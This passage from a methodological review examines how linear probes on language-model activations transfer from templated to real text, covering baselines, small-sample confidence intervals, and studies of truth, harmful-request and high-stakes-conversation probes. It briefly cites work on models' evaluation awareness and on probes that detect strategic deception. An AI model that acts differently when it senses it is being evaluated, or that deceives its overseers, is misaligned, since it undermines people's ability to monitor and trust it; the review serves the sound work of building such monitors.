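A paper should therefore report both the AUROC and the accuracy at the frozen threshold. Setting a new threshold requires real texts that are left out of the test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) sets its threshold on the same dataset that it uses to score the probes. This does not affect the AUROCs, but an accuracy calculated at that threshold would be too high.

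### Baselines and refitted probes

The wording baseline has to be tested on the same new text as the probe. In the XSTest study, the best classifier that used only the text had an AUROC of 0.73 on XSTest, and the probes scored between 0.88 and 0.93. When the researchers applied the classifier to OR-Bench without refitting, it scored 0.64. The probes' lead there was between 0.03 and 0.20, and for one model the confidence intervals of the probe and the classifier overlapped. Comparing them only on XSTest would have made the probes' advantage look larger than it was on the new text.

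A word-count baseline is especially weak when it is trained on a few templates and tested on forum posts, because few of the words in the posts appear in the templates. Word vectors are a fairer comparison. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) applied them to stories written to convey one of 12 emotions without naming it. The average of each story's word vectors, which contains no information about word order or context, separated each emotion from the others with a mean AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 on new topics. A probe that succeeds on new topics with the obvious word removed could therefore be relying on related vocabulary.

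Even simpler baselines can be hard to beat. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) describes probes that predict how many propositions a sentence contains. The number of tokens alone had a correlation of 0.81 with the right answer, higher than for two of the three probes. The probes still had some value, since their correlations were 0.40 to 0.49 after the researchers controlled for length. Probes and length baselines have to be compared on the same sentences, because the mix of sentence lengths varies between collections.

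The balance of labels also provides a baseline. If the writers of 80 out of 100 forum posts want recognition, a classifier that always predicts recognition has an accuracy of 0.80. *How Much is Left?* (2026), whose probes predict how many tokens of an answer remain, compares each transferred probe with a constant guess equal to the new dataset's median. One probe had an average error of 229 tokens, compared with 172 for the constant guess.

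Two further checks test whether the comparison works. *Narrow Decision Models* plants known cues in the data to make sure that its surface classifier can find them. If a baseline misses a planted cue, its chance-level score on the real text is weak evidence that the text lacks surface cues. The other check replaces the probe with random directions. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a probe's AUROC at one layer was 0.18. Random directions at that layer varied so much that 0.18 was within their range, so the low score doesn't show that the probe ranks the examples backwards.

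Refitting a probe on the real text isn't worthwhile with 24 texts, because holding some out leaves too few to fit or test it. Refitting can be a problem with larger sets too. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, a refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on the contrast of interest, but it also scored 1.00 at every layer on a control contrast in which only the version of the text differed. A high score from a refitted probe is therefore less informative about the concept than a high score from a frozen probe.

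### Twenty-three hand-written messages

Kwon followed part of this procedure, fitting a probe on templated messages and then writing 23 messages without a template, varying their length, tone and topic. One reads "just got back from my first 5k, didn't stop once". The probe at layer 24 classified all 23 correctly. It had also scored highest on the templates at that layer, so Kwon didn't need to use the new messages to choose one. Because the result is an accuracy rather than an AUROC, both the ranking and the threshold must have worked.

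Kwon calls this a "smoke test", an engineers' term for a quick check that would catch only a gross fault. It does rule out the possibility that the probe depended on the exact sentences in the templates. Those sentences did not appear in the new messages, so such a probe would have got many of the messages wrong.

The result could still have subtler explanations. Kwon reports no wording baseline for the 23 messages, so readers can't tell whether vocabulary alone would separate them. Someone writing a typical message from a proud sender will probably mention an achievement, and someone writing a request for criticism will probably mention a problem or a decision. A classifier based on word vectors might connect these with "proud" and "flaws" in the templates. Kwon also gives a single accuracy for both classes, so readers can't tell how many examples there were of each.

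Author-written text is useful because it can include combinations that the templates lack and that might take months to find, such as a sender who is obviously proud and still wants blunt criticism. If the probe fails on these, the author has learned something important with little effort. A success is weaker evidence, because an author who knows the intended labels will probably write few of the half-finished, ambiguous or contradictory messages that real people send.

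No one else checked the labels on Kwon's 23 messages. In another part of the study, Kwon and two independent raters judged 60 of the model's replies without knowing how they had been produced. The independent raters' agreement was 0.70 (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The same people could have labelled the 23 messages in a few minutes, and any disagreement would have shown which messages were unclear.

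Kwon mostly describes the test cautiously, and says that the result is not evidence of how the probe would perform in ordinary use. But Kwon refers to the 23 as "real messages" in an appendix, and uses them in the main text to support the claim that models infer intentions that senders do not state. One message ends "wanted to tell someone", which nearly states the sender's intention.

### Other small checks

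In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested a frozen probe on sentences from Wikipedia. They studied how a model handles a word that the tokenizer has split. "Table" is normally one token, but it can also be entered as "ta" and "ble", and the model then has to combine the pieces. Busigin and Pinter counted a split word as successful if its activation near the last layer closely resembled the intact word's activation. They then fitted a difference-of-averages probe to predict success from an early layer, using only words without a surrounding sentence.

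On Llama-2-7B, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on new words standing alone and 0.91 on different words placed in Wikipedia sentences. A probe refitted on the sentences reached 0.97. Across all 12 models, the frozen probe's AUROC was at most 0.04 lower on sentences than on words alone. Busigin and Pinter had chosen the layer in advance with an experiment that swapped activations between runs. The choice of layer mattered because the frozen probe scored well below the refitted one at deeper layers. The scores cover only clear cases, because Busigin and Pinter used only the fifth of words with the most successful splits and the fifth with the least.

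Other researchers answer the objection with a second constructed dataset. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) fitted a probe for the direction of cause and effect on prompts about familiar things, then tested it on CounterBench prompts, which use nonsense words. The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.91, which is good evidence that it did not rely on particular nouns, but the second dataset is as artificial as the first.

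| Study | Test text and size | Source of labels | Probe | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon | 23 messages written by the author | The author | Frozen | None reported for these messages |
| Busigin and Pinter | Wikipedia sentences, with at most about 1,790 held-out words | The model's own activations | Frozen and refitted | Shuffled labels |
| *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* | OR-Bench prompts | The benchmark | Frozen | Word classifier on the same transfer |
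| *Causal Tongue-Tie* | CounterBench prompts with nonsense words | The way the prompts are built | Frozen | Probe fitted on statements that contradict common sense |

None of these tests combines found text with labels from people who judged that text. Busigin and Pinter used found sentences, but they could use so many words because they calculated the labels without having to judge meaning. Labelling Kwon's concept requires human judgement, and Kwon tested it on the smallest set. The 84 medical questions that Mishra and colleagues collected come closer to the full procedure, because members of the public wrote them and clinicians' replies supplied the correct claims.

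### How much a small set can show

A perfect score on a few texts is compatible with a fairly high error rate. If a probe's true accuracy on some kind of text is p, the probability that it gets n independent texts right is pⁿ. The exact 95% interval for a perfect score starts at the value of p for which this probability is 0.025:

lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

For 23 correct out of 23, the lower limit on accuracy is about 0.85, so Kwon's result is consistent with a probe that gets one message in seven wrong. For 50 out of 50, the limit is 0.93. A single mistake in 23 would lower it to 0.78. The uncertainty is larger for each class separately. If the writers of 12 messages wanted recognition and the writers of the other 11 wanted criticism, the lower limits would be 0.74 and 0.72.

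The uncertainty of an AUROC depends on the number of texts in each class. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for its standard error in 1982. With an AUROC of A, n₁ positive texts and n₂ negative ones, the formula is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂)

Here Q₁ is the probability that two random positive texts both score higher than a random negative one, which Hanley and McNeil approximate as A/(2 − A). Q₂ is the probability that one random positive text scores higher than two random negative ones, approximately 2A²/(1 + A). For an AUROC of 0.90, these are about 0.818 and 0.853. With 12 texts in each class,

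SE² = [0.09 + 11(0.008) + 11(0.043)] / 144 ≈ 0.0045

and the standard error is 0.067. An approximate 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.77 to above the maximum of 1.

| Texts in each class | Standard error of an AUROC of 0.90 | Lower limit of accuracy if every text is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.067 | 0.86 |
| 25 | 0.046 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.032 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.98 |

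Increasing the set from 12 to 50 texts per class halves the standard error, but adding another 50 reduces it by less than 0.01. When the AUROC is perfect, the formula gives a standard error of zero, however few texts there are. Resampling the texts also gives zero, because every resample has a perfect score. When a small set produces a perfect result, it is safer to report the exact interval for accuracy.

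The difference between the probe's score and the baseline's needs its own confidence interval. Both classify the same texts, and a text that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other, so the difference can be estimated more precisely than either score. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, one probe's correlation was 0.042 lower than the token count's, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.081 to −0.006. A researcher with a small set can calculate such an interval by resampling the texts many times and recomputing both scores and their difference each time.

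### Texts from one author

All of these calculations assume that the texts are independent. Texts by one author are not, because they share vocabulary, habits and a view of the task. If the probe handles one of them correctly, it is more likely to handle the others correctly too. Let ρ be the correlation between two texts by the same author in whether the probe gets them right. Then n texts by one author are worth about

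n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

texts by different authors. With an invented but modest ρ of 0.1, 23 texts count as about seven. A perfect score on seven independent texts has a lower limit of only 0.59. Writing more doesn't help much, because even 1,000 texts by this author would count as about ten. Fifty texts by 50 people would count as 50, and 50 texts by ten people as about 36. Nobody can estimate ρ from Kwon's messages, since they have one author and the probe made no mistakes. But the formula explains why finding new authors is better than asking the same one for more.

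A website, a benchmark or a language model can be a single source in the same way. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) uses 205,200 stories, all written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. It limits its conclusions to emotion as Claude presents it in fiction and does not extend them to naturally occurring text. Texts that vary the same facts are not independent either. The 420 texts in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* describe only 70 events, so a researcher who resamples them should draw whole events rather than single texts. Kwon similarly notes that the intervals for the model's replies may be slightly too narrow because many of the messages have the same ending.

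### Testing several concepts

Testing more concepts makes it more likely that at least one useless probe will appear to work. On 24 balanced texts, a probe that guesses at random gets at least 17 right about 3% of the time, and most researchers would accept that score as evidence that the probe works. If a researcher tests ten useless probes on separate sets of this size, there is about a 28% chance that at least one gets 17 or more right. If the researcher reports only that success, readers can't distinguish it from a real effect found by testing a single concept.

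Choosing the headline concepts in advance prevents this selection only if the paper reports all of them. Kwon gives a good example of reporting a failed prediction, although it did not involve a natural-text test. Kwon registered in advance that a geometric measure would be clearly higher in three of the six models than in the other three. Two of the models predicted to be higher were, but the third had the lowest value of all six. Kwon reported the result as inconclusive and made no claim from it.

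A study that tests several concepts can also require stronger evidence for each. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compares its probes with probes fitted on shuffled labels and adjusts the results with the Holm–Bonferroni method. For k tests at the 5% level, this method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Suppose three headline concepts have p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.04. All three are below 0.05, but only the first passes, because 0.03 is larger than 0.05/2 and the method stops there. The method works only if k counts every concept the researcher tried, including any the paper doesn't report.

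## What transfer experiments have found

In transfer tests, the performance of frozen probes has ranged from almost no loss to chance. How to interpret a low score depends partly on how well a refitted probe does on the same text.

### How to read a failure

Suppose a probe passes if it beats the baseline on the new text by more than the uncertainty in the difference. The frozen and refitted probes can each pass or fail, so there are four possible outcomes.

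| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The direction from the old text also works on the new text |
| Passes | Fails | Something went wrong with the refitting, such as too few texts |
| Fails | Passes | The new text carries a readable signal, but the old direction or threshold misses it |
| Fails | Fails | Neither probe found a signal at this layer and position |

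A frozen probe's failure on new text does not show that the information is absent. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a truth probe failed on conversations with rivals, but a probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals could still recover the truth there. A refitted probe may rely on new cues, however, so its success also needs to be checked.

Even when both probes fail, the model may still carry the information at another token or layer, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Wrong labels or a small sample could also explain the failure. Ruling these out strengthens the case that the model lacks the information, but a probe can't prove that it does.

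When a frozen probe succeeds on new text but a probe refitted on that text fails, the most likely explanation is that the refitted probe overfitted a small sample. The frozen probe is a linear classifier that separates the classes in the new text, so refitting with enough labelled examples should find one about as good.

Many results fall between a pass and a fail. For these, a researcher can calculate how much of the readable signal the frozen probe recovers:

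share recovered = (frozen score − chance) / (refitted score − chance)

If the frozen probe has an AUROC of 0.70 and the refitted one 0.90, the share is 0.20/0.40, or one half.

### Split words in Wikipedia sentences

Busigin and Pinter reported one of the clearest successes, with a probe that predicts whether a model will put a split word back together. When they moved the probe from isolated words to Wikipedia sentences on Llama-2-7B without refitting it, its AUROC fell by 0.03, and it recovered 87% of the signal that a refitted probe found there. Across all 12 models, the median difference between the frozen probe's scores on isolated words and in sentences was 0.004. Scores on isolated words ranged from 0.76 to 0.94, so a small loss didn't always mean a high score.

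Busigin and Pinter can explain why the probe transferred. It reads layer 2, where the activation at the last piece of the word contains information from the earlier pieces but little from the rest of the sentence, so it still resembles the activation for the word alone. Activations in deeper layers contain more context, which would explain why the frozen probe does worse there. This explanation also limits how far the result applies to other concepts. Whether a statement is true or what a sender wants depends on the whole text, so no probe could detect either from activations that lack that context.

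The sentences were real, but the experiment split words that the tokenizer would normally have kept whole. It had to leave out rare names and technical terms, which models do receive in pieces, because these have no intact version for comparison. The labels do reflect the model's behaviour. For the fifth of words with the best reconstructions, the model's most probable next token matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the worst fifth.

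The probe could have relied partly on a simpler cue, the pieces that make up each word. Busigin and Pinter held out whole words, but the same pieces recur in different words, as "or" does at the end of both "poor" and "error". If some pieces usually lead to failure, a probe could detect them in any sentence. The probe scored 0.49 to 0.52 with shuffled labels, which rules out an accident of fitting but not this cue. A baseline trained only on the pieces would show how well they predict failure.

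### The asymmetry between natural and synthetic text

*How Much is Left?* provides the most direct comparison of training texts. Its probes predict, at each token of a model's answer, how many tokens remain. Two of its seven datasets are synthetic, with prompts that ask the model to count up to or down from a number. The other five, which the paper calls natural, are existing question sets, including maths problems and trivia. However, the probes read the answers, which the models wrote in all seven datasets. The study therefore compares varied prompts with templated ones, and none of the test text is human writing.

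The researchers tested each frozen probe on the other datasets and compared it with a baseline that always guesses the test data's median. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, probes fitted on natural datasets beat the baseline in 29 of 44 tests, and probes fitted on synthetic datasets did so in 2 of 28. In both of those 2 tests, the probe was fitted on counting up and tested on counting down. Natural probes beat the baseline in 10 of 18 tests on synthetic data, and synthetic probes in none of 22 tests on natural data.

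The table gives the average errors, in tokens, for Llama-3.1-8B. GSM8K contains school maths problems, MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions, and OpenThoughts contains problems that need long reasoning.

| Fitted on | Counting up | Counting down | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | OpenThoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 118 | 118 | 70 | 172 | 188 |
| Counting up | 35 | 99 | 101 | 229 | 280 |
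| Counting down | 184 | 4 | 88 | 236 | 279 |
| GSM8K | 131 | 150 | 39 | 164 | 200 |
| MMLU-Pro | 105 | 119 | 64 | 122 | 147 |
| OpenThoughts | 100 | 101 | 108 | 133 | 137 |

Every probe beat the constant guess on its own dataset, so wherever a frozen probe failed on another dataset, a probe fitted on that dataset succeeded. But many of the frozen probes' successes were modest. On the counting-up dataset, the OpenThoughts probe reduced the error from 118 to 100, while a probe fitted on that dataset reduced it to 35. The frozen probe achieved only about a fifth of the fitted probe's improvement.

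The researchers suggest that in synthetic prompts the length of the answer depends on a single feature, so a probe can use any direction that correlates with that feature. Natural questions require a direction that works for many kinds of prompt. The counting datasets may be an example. When a model counts down, the number it has just written almost exactly determines how many numbers remain. When it counts up, a larger current number means that fewer remain. A probe that learned to read the current number from counting down would do worse than a constant guess on counting up, which is consistent with the error of 184 measured there. The study does not test this explanation.

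The synthetic datasets also had less training data, with 301 answers each compared with 7,473 in GSM8K. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenThoughts had only about 500 usable answers for Llama and its probe still passed three of its four tests. The measure may also exaggerate the failures, since a probe that ranks positions correctly but is always 200 tokens too high has a large average error. Similarly, a frozen threshold can fail while the AUROC stays high.

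Probes fitted on natural text did not always transfer either. A probe fitted on GSM8K failed three of its four tests on Llama, but one fitted on the same dataset passed all six on Olmo-3-7B. The pooled counts overstate the amount of evidence because all the tests of one probe share the same fitting data.

### Lists without their numbers

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, describe a probe whose accuracy fell to chance after a change in layout. They gave a network nine numbered sentences and added the same vector to the activations of every word in one of them. A linear probe then read the activation at a later token and predicted which of the nine they had altered, so chance accuracy was 11.1%.

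The networks in this test had the architecture of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, but random weights. When the added vector was eight times as long as a typical activation, probes identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time on held-out sentences in the same layout. In a transfer test, frozen probes scored 20.6% to 28.9% on new text with numbered sentences. When Rubin and colleagues removed labels such as "SENTENCE 4:", accuracy fell to between 11.1% and 12.2%.

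The sentences were the same with and without the labels, so new vocabulary can't explain the second fall. But removing the labels also shortened the input and moved each sentence closer to the token the probe read, so the test doesn't show whether the probe depended on the labels or on the positions. Rubin and colleagues note this, and add that the failure does not show that location information was missing. Refitting a probe on the unnumbered lists would help settle whether it was.

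This result shows that a probe can depend on layout when its label has nothing to do with the wording. Because a random network has learned nothing about language, the result is not evidence of how a trained model represents a concept like truth.

### Truth in altered statements

The online post *How well do truth probes generalise?*, an early comparison of truth probes, reported encouraging results. It fitted about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, one for each combination of eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, and tested each on all the datasets. It measured "recovered accuracy", the frozen probe's accuracy divided by that of the best probe fitted on the target dataset. From the middle layers onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%, and the best averaged 92.8%.

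This measure overstates transfer because it doesn't subtract chance accuracy. Suppose the best probe fitted on a two-choice dataset gets 62% right. A frozen probe that guesses gets 50% right, so it counts as recovering 81% of the best probe's accuracy. The formula given earlier would score it at zero. The post does not list the best accuracies, so readers can't tell how much this affects the 36% figure.

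Eight of the datasets insert existing text, such as film reviews and news articles, into a fixed question. Probes fitted on these generally transferred better than probes fitted on bare statement templates, including the city sentences of Marks and Tegmark. However, probes fitted on the template that joins two city statements with "and" transferred best of all. The groups of datasets also differ in their prompts and in the point at which the text determines the answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of templates.

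In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model's own signal weakens as the text changes, which frozen probes can't show. They altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, reversing the clause order, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. They then fitted and tested probes on each altered version, analysing more than 2,000 probes on ten models and four datasets.

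The study measured how unusual a text was by its perplexity, which is higher when the words are less predictable to the model. In one model family with public training data, perplexity closely tracked how often the word sequences occurred in that data. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, and at about the same rate on exam questions that the model answered correctly.

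This is stronger evidence against the signal than a failed frozen probe, because refitting allowed a new direction for each kind of text. But some of the alterations may have damaged the statements, since a typo in a name can make the fact unclear and a machine translation can contain mistakes. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that the alterations are artificial and that stray punctuation is unlikely in ordinary use. A lower score on garbled text doesn't show how the probes would perform on unusual but well-written sentences.

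Levinstein and Herrmann found that small non-linear probes fail on negated statements when applied without refitting. Haller and colleagues later refitted a probe of the same type on negated statements, and its score hardly changed. Together, these results suggest that negated statements carry a readable truth signal that the probes miss without refitting.

### Truth in medical questions

Mishra and colleagues separated several changes that most transfer tests combine. They fitted probes on medical exam questions that a language model had rewritten in textbook style, then tested them on text that differed in writing style, medical specialty or question source. Averaged over four models, the AUROC on new textbook-style facts was 0.775. It fell by 0.095 in the other three styles, which were also model-written, and by 0.031 in new specialties.

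The loss from a change of style depends partly on the choice of layer. For the main figure, Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each style, using the same texts they used to calculate the score. The loss ranged from 0.080 to 0.160 across three rules for choosing the layer. It was largest for clinical notes, which contain fragments and abbreviations.

Changing the source of the questions had a larger effect. The frozen probes' AUROC fell by 0.12 on MMLU-medical, another set of exam questions, and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams. Their scores on MedMCQA were between 0.52 and 0.60. Mishra and colleagues suspected that the format caused the drop, so they had a model rewrite 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of the original exam. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.561 to 0.559. They conclude by elimination that the cause is probably how the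 exam writers constructed the wrong answers, but they did not measure this directly.

This study also tested the same probes on the 84 questions posted by members of the public, which are the closest it has to real text.

| Model | New facts in textbook style | Questions from the public | Loss on MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.733 | 0.542 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.768 | 0.606 | 0.21 |
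| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.795 | 0.695 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.802 | 0.680 | 0.20 |

The two larger models did better on the public's questions, with scores similar to those for the imitated patient and colloquial styles. Even these scores are low for a tool meant to catch medical errors. Across the model-written styles, asking the same two models whether the answer was correct and reading the probability of "Yes" worked about as well as the probe. The probe's transfer is therefore evidence of a readable signal, but it gives little reason to prefer the probe to this simpler method.

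These results complicate the idea that truth probes work only on text that resembles the model's training data. The clinical-note and colloquial versions had six to seven times the perplexity of the original questions, yet probe scores fell by an average of only 0.095 across styles. In contrast, Haller and colleagues found that translation lowered the scores of refitted probes without measurably raising perplexity.

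### From model-written text to real conversations

The strongest evidence that probes fitted on artificial text can work on real text comes from a study of high-stakes conversations, in which an AI system's response could lead to serious harm. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on layer 31 activations from Llama-3.3-70B as it processed text written by GPT-4o. They then tested the probes, without refitting them, on six other datasets. They classify five of these as natural, including medical records and chats in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers. The sixth, which contained conversations involving software tools, was synthetic. The mean AUROC was above 0.91.

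Their first versions of the fitting data contained particular words that revealed the label. They therefore asked GPT-4o to invent situations first, then write messages about each in different tones, lengths, styles and languages. They also removed examples that a word-count classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data. People who checked samples largely agreed with the labels, but the probes could have learned to reproduce how GPT-4o labels high stakes, including any mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues also discarded texts that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. Real conversations would include such texts, so the score applies only to clear cases.

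McKenzie and colleagues compared the probes with language models that they had either fine-tuned or prompted to classify the conversations. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized models while using a tiny fraction of the compute. On one of two datasets kept entirely out of development, the probes beat every language model except the largest. They did worse than nearly all of the language models on the other dataset, which concerned mental health, and the researchers could not explain why.

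The AUROC also overstates how useful the probe was as an alarm. With the threshold set so that 1% of low-stakes conversations trigger it, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. If 100 out of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would flag 43 of them along with 99 low-stakes ones, so fewer than a third of its warnings would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues therefore propose using it as a first filter that takes little compute, with a larger model checking the uncertain cases.

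Further training on as few as 32 examples from the target datasets improved the probes. Training on the synthetic data first still helped when 256 real examples were available. This suggests that synthetic and real text can complement each other, and that a small amount of new data may be enough to repair a failed transfer.

Two related studies used less natural test text or tested a different concept. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt report that their probes for who has which job carry over from templates to short stories and Spanish translations. Both test sets were rewritten from templated facts, so they test new wording and a new language but not facts taken from existing text. In *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple instructed pairs and tested them on more realistic deception. McKenzie and colleagues cite that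 study as showing that probes can reliably detect deception across diverse datasets.

### What might explain the successes

The table brings together the main frozen-probe results. The scores can't be ranked against each other, because the tasks and measures differ.

| Study | Model | Fitted on | Tested on | Comparison | Frozen result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busigin and Pinter | Llama-2-7B | Isolated split words | Wikipedia sentences with artificial splits | 0.94 on isolated words | AUROC 0.91 |
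| McKenzie and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Text by GPT-4o | Five natural datasets and one synthetic | Fine-tuned and prompted language models | Mean AUROC above 0.91 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Four models, 2–8B | Model-written textbook style | Questions posted by the public | 0.73 to 0.80 on textbook style | AUROC 0.54 to 0.70 |
| *How Much is Left?* | Three models, 7–8B | Answers to natural questions | Model-written answers in other datasets | Constant guess | Better in 29 of 44 tests |
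| *How Much is Left?* | The same three | Answers to counting prompts | Model-written answers in other datasets | Constant guess | Better in 2 of 28 tests |
| Rubin and colleagues | OLMo 3 32B with random weights | Numbered sentences | The same kind of text without numbers | Chance, 11.1% | 11.1% to 12.2% |

How different the new text looks does not predict whether a probe will transfer to it. Mishra and colleagues found that the public's questions differed more from the fitting text than MedMCQA did on every surface measure they used, yet the probes on the larger models did better on the public's questions. When Rubin and colleagues changed only the sentence labels, the probe's performance fell to chance.

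Variety in the text used to fit a probe is a more promising explanation, though still a conjecture. If the examples vary enough, few features other than the concept will predict the label in all of them. This would explain the weak transfer from counting prompts and the success of GPT-4o's deliberately varied messages. But the medical results only partly support it. Training on all four styles raised the average AUROC on the three non-textbook styles by 0.061, yet over all four styles the mixed probe scored 0.729, almost the same as a probe fitted on the patient style alone (0.728).

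Transfer may also depend on where the probe reads, though this too is conjecture. Busigin and Pinter read the end of the word before much context had arrived, and Mishra and colleagues ended every input with the same question. The best probes of McKenzie and colleagues combined activations from the whole conversation, while those that read only the last token did consistently worse. In the unnumbered lists, by contrast, the distance between the sentences and the reading point had changed. Rubin and colleagues varied only that distance in numbered lists, and accuracy in the random networks fell from 31.5% just after the list to 21.5% after 256 more tokens. But they fitted a new probe at each distance, so the result shows how the signal fades, not whether a frozen probe transfers better from some positions than others.

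Probes on larger models do not reliably transfer better. In the medical study, probes on the two larger models did better than those on the two smaller models on the public's questions. But their scores fell more when the writing style changed, and about as much on MedMCQA. When Haller and colleagues refitted non-linear probes on altered statements, scores fell most steeply in a 70-billion-parameter model, the largest they tested.

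To test the conjecture about variety directly, a researcher could fit one probe on 1,000 sentences from a single template and another on 1,000 sentences spread over 100 templates, keeping the facts, layer and reading position the same. If variety is the cause, the second probe should do better on the same real text.

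## What a reading that survives transfer shows

A paper that says a model "represents" a concept may be making any of five claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is readable in these templates | The probe beats shuffled labels and a wording baseline on held-out items | The probe may fail in any other frame |
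| It is readable across wordings | The probe also works on held-out templates, including one that lacks the suspected cue | One author's wordings may share a habit |
| It is readable in this real text | A frozen probe beats the baseline on text from another source | Something that accompanies the concept may be present in both kinds of text |
| The probe reads the concept and not a correlate | The probe follows the concept in texts where the two disagree | The test covers only the correlates that the researcher thought of |
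| The model uses the concept | Changing the information in the activations changes the output as predicted, and other changes of the same size do not | The change may have affected other information too |

Successful transfer to real text supports the claim that the concept is readable in that text. It does not show whether the probe reads the concept or a correlate, or whether the model uses the information. These two questions are separate. If a model refuses requests because they sound dangerous, a probe for how dangerous a request sounds reads only a correlate of harm, but the model uses that correlate.

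### Correlates that survive transfer

A surface cue is a feature of the wording. A correlate here means a property of the text's meaning that tends to accompany the concept, as plausibility accompanies truth. A template's surface cues usually don't carry over to natural text, because they are accidents of how one researcher wrote the frames. But true statements tend to be plausible wherever they occur, so a probe that reads plausibility will transfer well.

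If a probe reads only the correlate, its accuracy on new text is the share of texts in which the correlate and the concept agree. Suppose 95% of the requests people send are either harmful and dangerous-sounding or harmless and ordinary-sounding. A probe that reads only how dangerous a request sounds would be 95% accurate on those people's requests. The other 5% would reveal the problem, but a random sample of 24 requests would contain only about one of them, and a sample of 400 would contain about 20. Researchers therefore have to look for such requests or write them.

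XSTest's 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones were designed to share the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" has an unsafe counterpart about killing a person. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* always tested its probes on a type of prompt that it had left out of the fitting data, along with that type's unsafe counterpart. The probes clearly beat the best text-only classifier, so they were not just detecting alarming words.

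The AUROC of the same probes fell from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84 on the independently written prompts of OR-Bench. The study also counted how many prompts of each kind the probes flagged as unsafe at their default threshold. The prompts included 500 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, such as a request for three tips for staying healthy.

| Prompts | Sensitive topic | Labelled unsafe | Share flagged, four base models |
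|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench, toxic | Yes | Yes | 59% to 81% |
| OR-Bench, sounds harmful but is benign | Yes | No | 29% to 42% |
| Alpaca instructions | No | No | 0% to 3% |

The probes flagged the two benign groups at different rates, so they don't respond only to harm. They also flagged the two OR-Bench groups at different rates, so they don't respond only to the appearance of harm. They probably respond to some of both. If the study had compared the toxic prompts only with the Alpaca instructions, the probes would have looked like good detectors of harm.

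The table has no group of harmful requests that sound ordinary, so it can't show how many of those the probes would miss. The labels are also imperfect because they come from OR-Bench's own moderation, so some apparent false alarms may be requests that another judge would call harmful.

Fitting a probe on found text does not remove the problem either. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) fitted probes to tell German texts written by people from texts written by language models. One set contained segments from a local newspaper and generated imitations of them. Another contained short chat messages by students and by two language models. When applied to the chats, a probe fitted on the newspaper segments tended to score human messages as more machine-like than generated ones, with a median AUROC of about 0.37 for two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The features that marked newspaper text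 as machine-written apparently marked chat messages as human. Probes fitted on the chats transferred to the newspaper segments in the right direction, but weakly. A researcher who tested the newspaper probe only on more newspaper text would have seen an excellent score on real, correctly labeled text and could have mistaken the probe for a general detector of machine authorship.

### Crossing intent with warmth

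The most direct way to test a suspected correlate is to vary it independently of the concept. Kwon did this for a version of the recognition and criticism messages in which the sender never states a wish. One sender mentions that the object is a birthday present for their mother, which suggests that they want appreciation. Another says it is going in their portfolio, which suggests that they want scrutiny. Probes classified these messages with 0.87 to 0.95 accuracy across six models, but birthday presents are also a warmer subject than portfolios, so the probes might have been detecting warmth.

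Kwon therefore wrote messages for all four combinations of context (warm or neutral) and intent (a wish for recognition or for criticism). A probe fitted on only the warm messages can't have learned to detect warmth, because the messages under both labels are warm. Its accuracy on the neutral messages was 0.83 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes fitted on the neutral messages had accuracies of 0.75 to 0.80 on the warm ones. The directions for intent and warmth were also nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.08 to 0.16.

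These results are good evidence that warmth alone did not produce the scores, but weaker evidence that a single direction carries intent in every context. Probes had an accuracy of 1.00 within the warm messages and within the neutral ones. Transfer from warm to neutral therefore kept about two thirds of the accuracy above chance in the Qwen model, (0.83 − 0.5)/(1.00 − 0.5), and only about a quarter in the Llama model. Some of the loss could come from a shifted threshold rather than a different direction, and an AUROC would have distinguished the two. Kwon concludes that the direction exists in both models but shifts with context.

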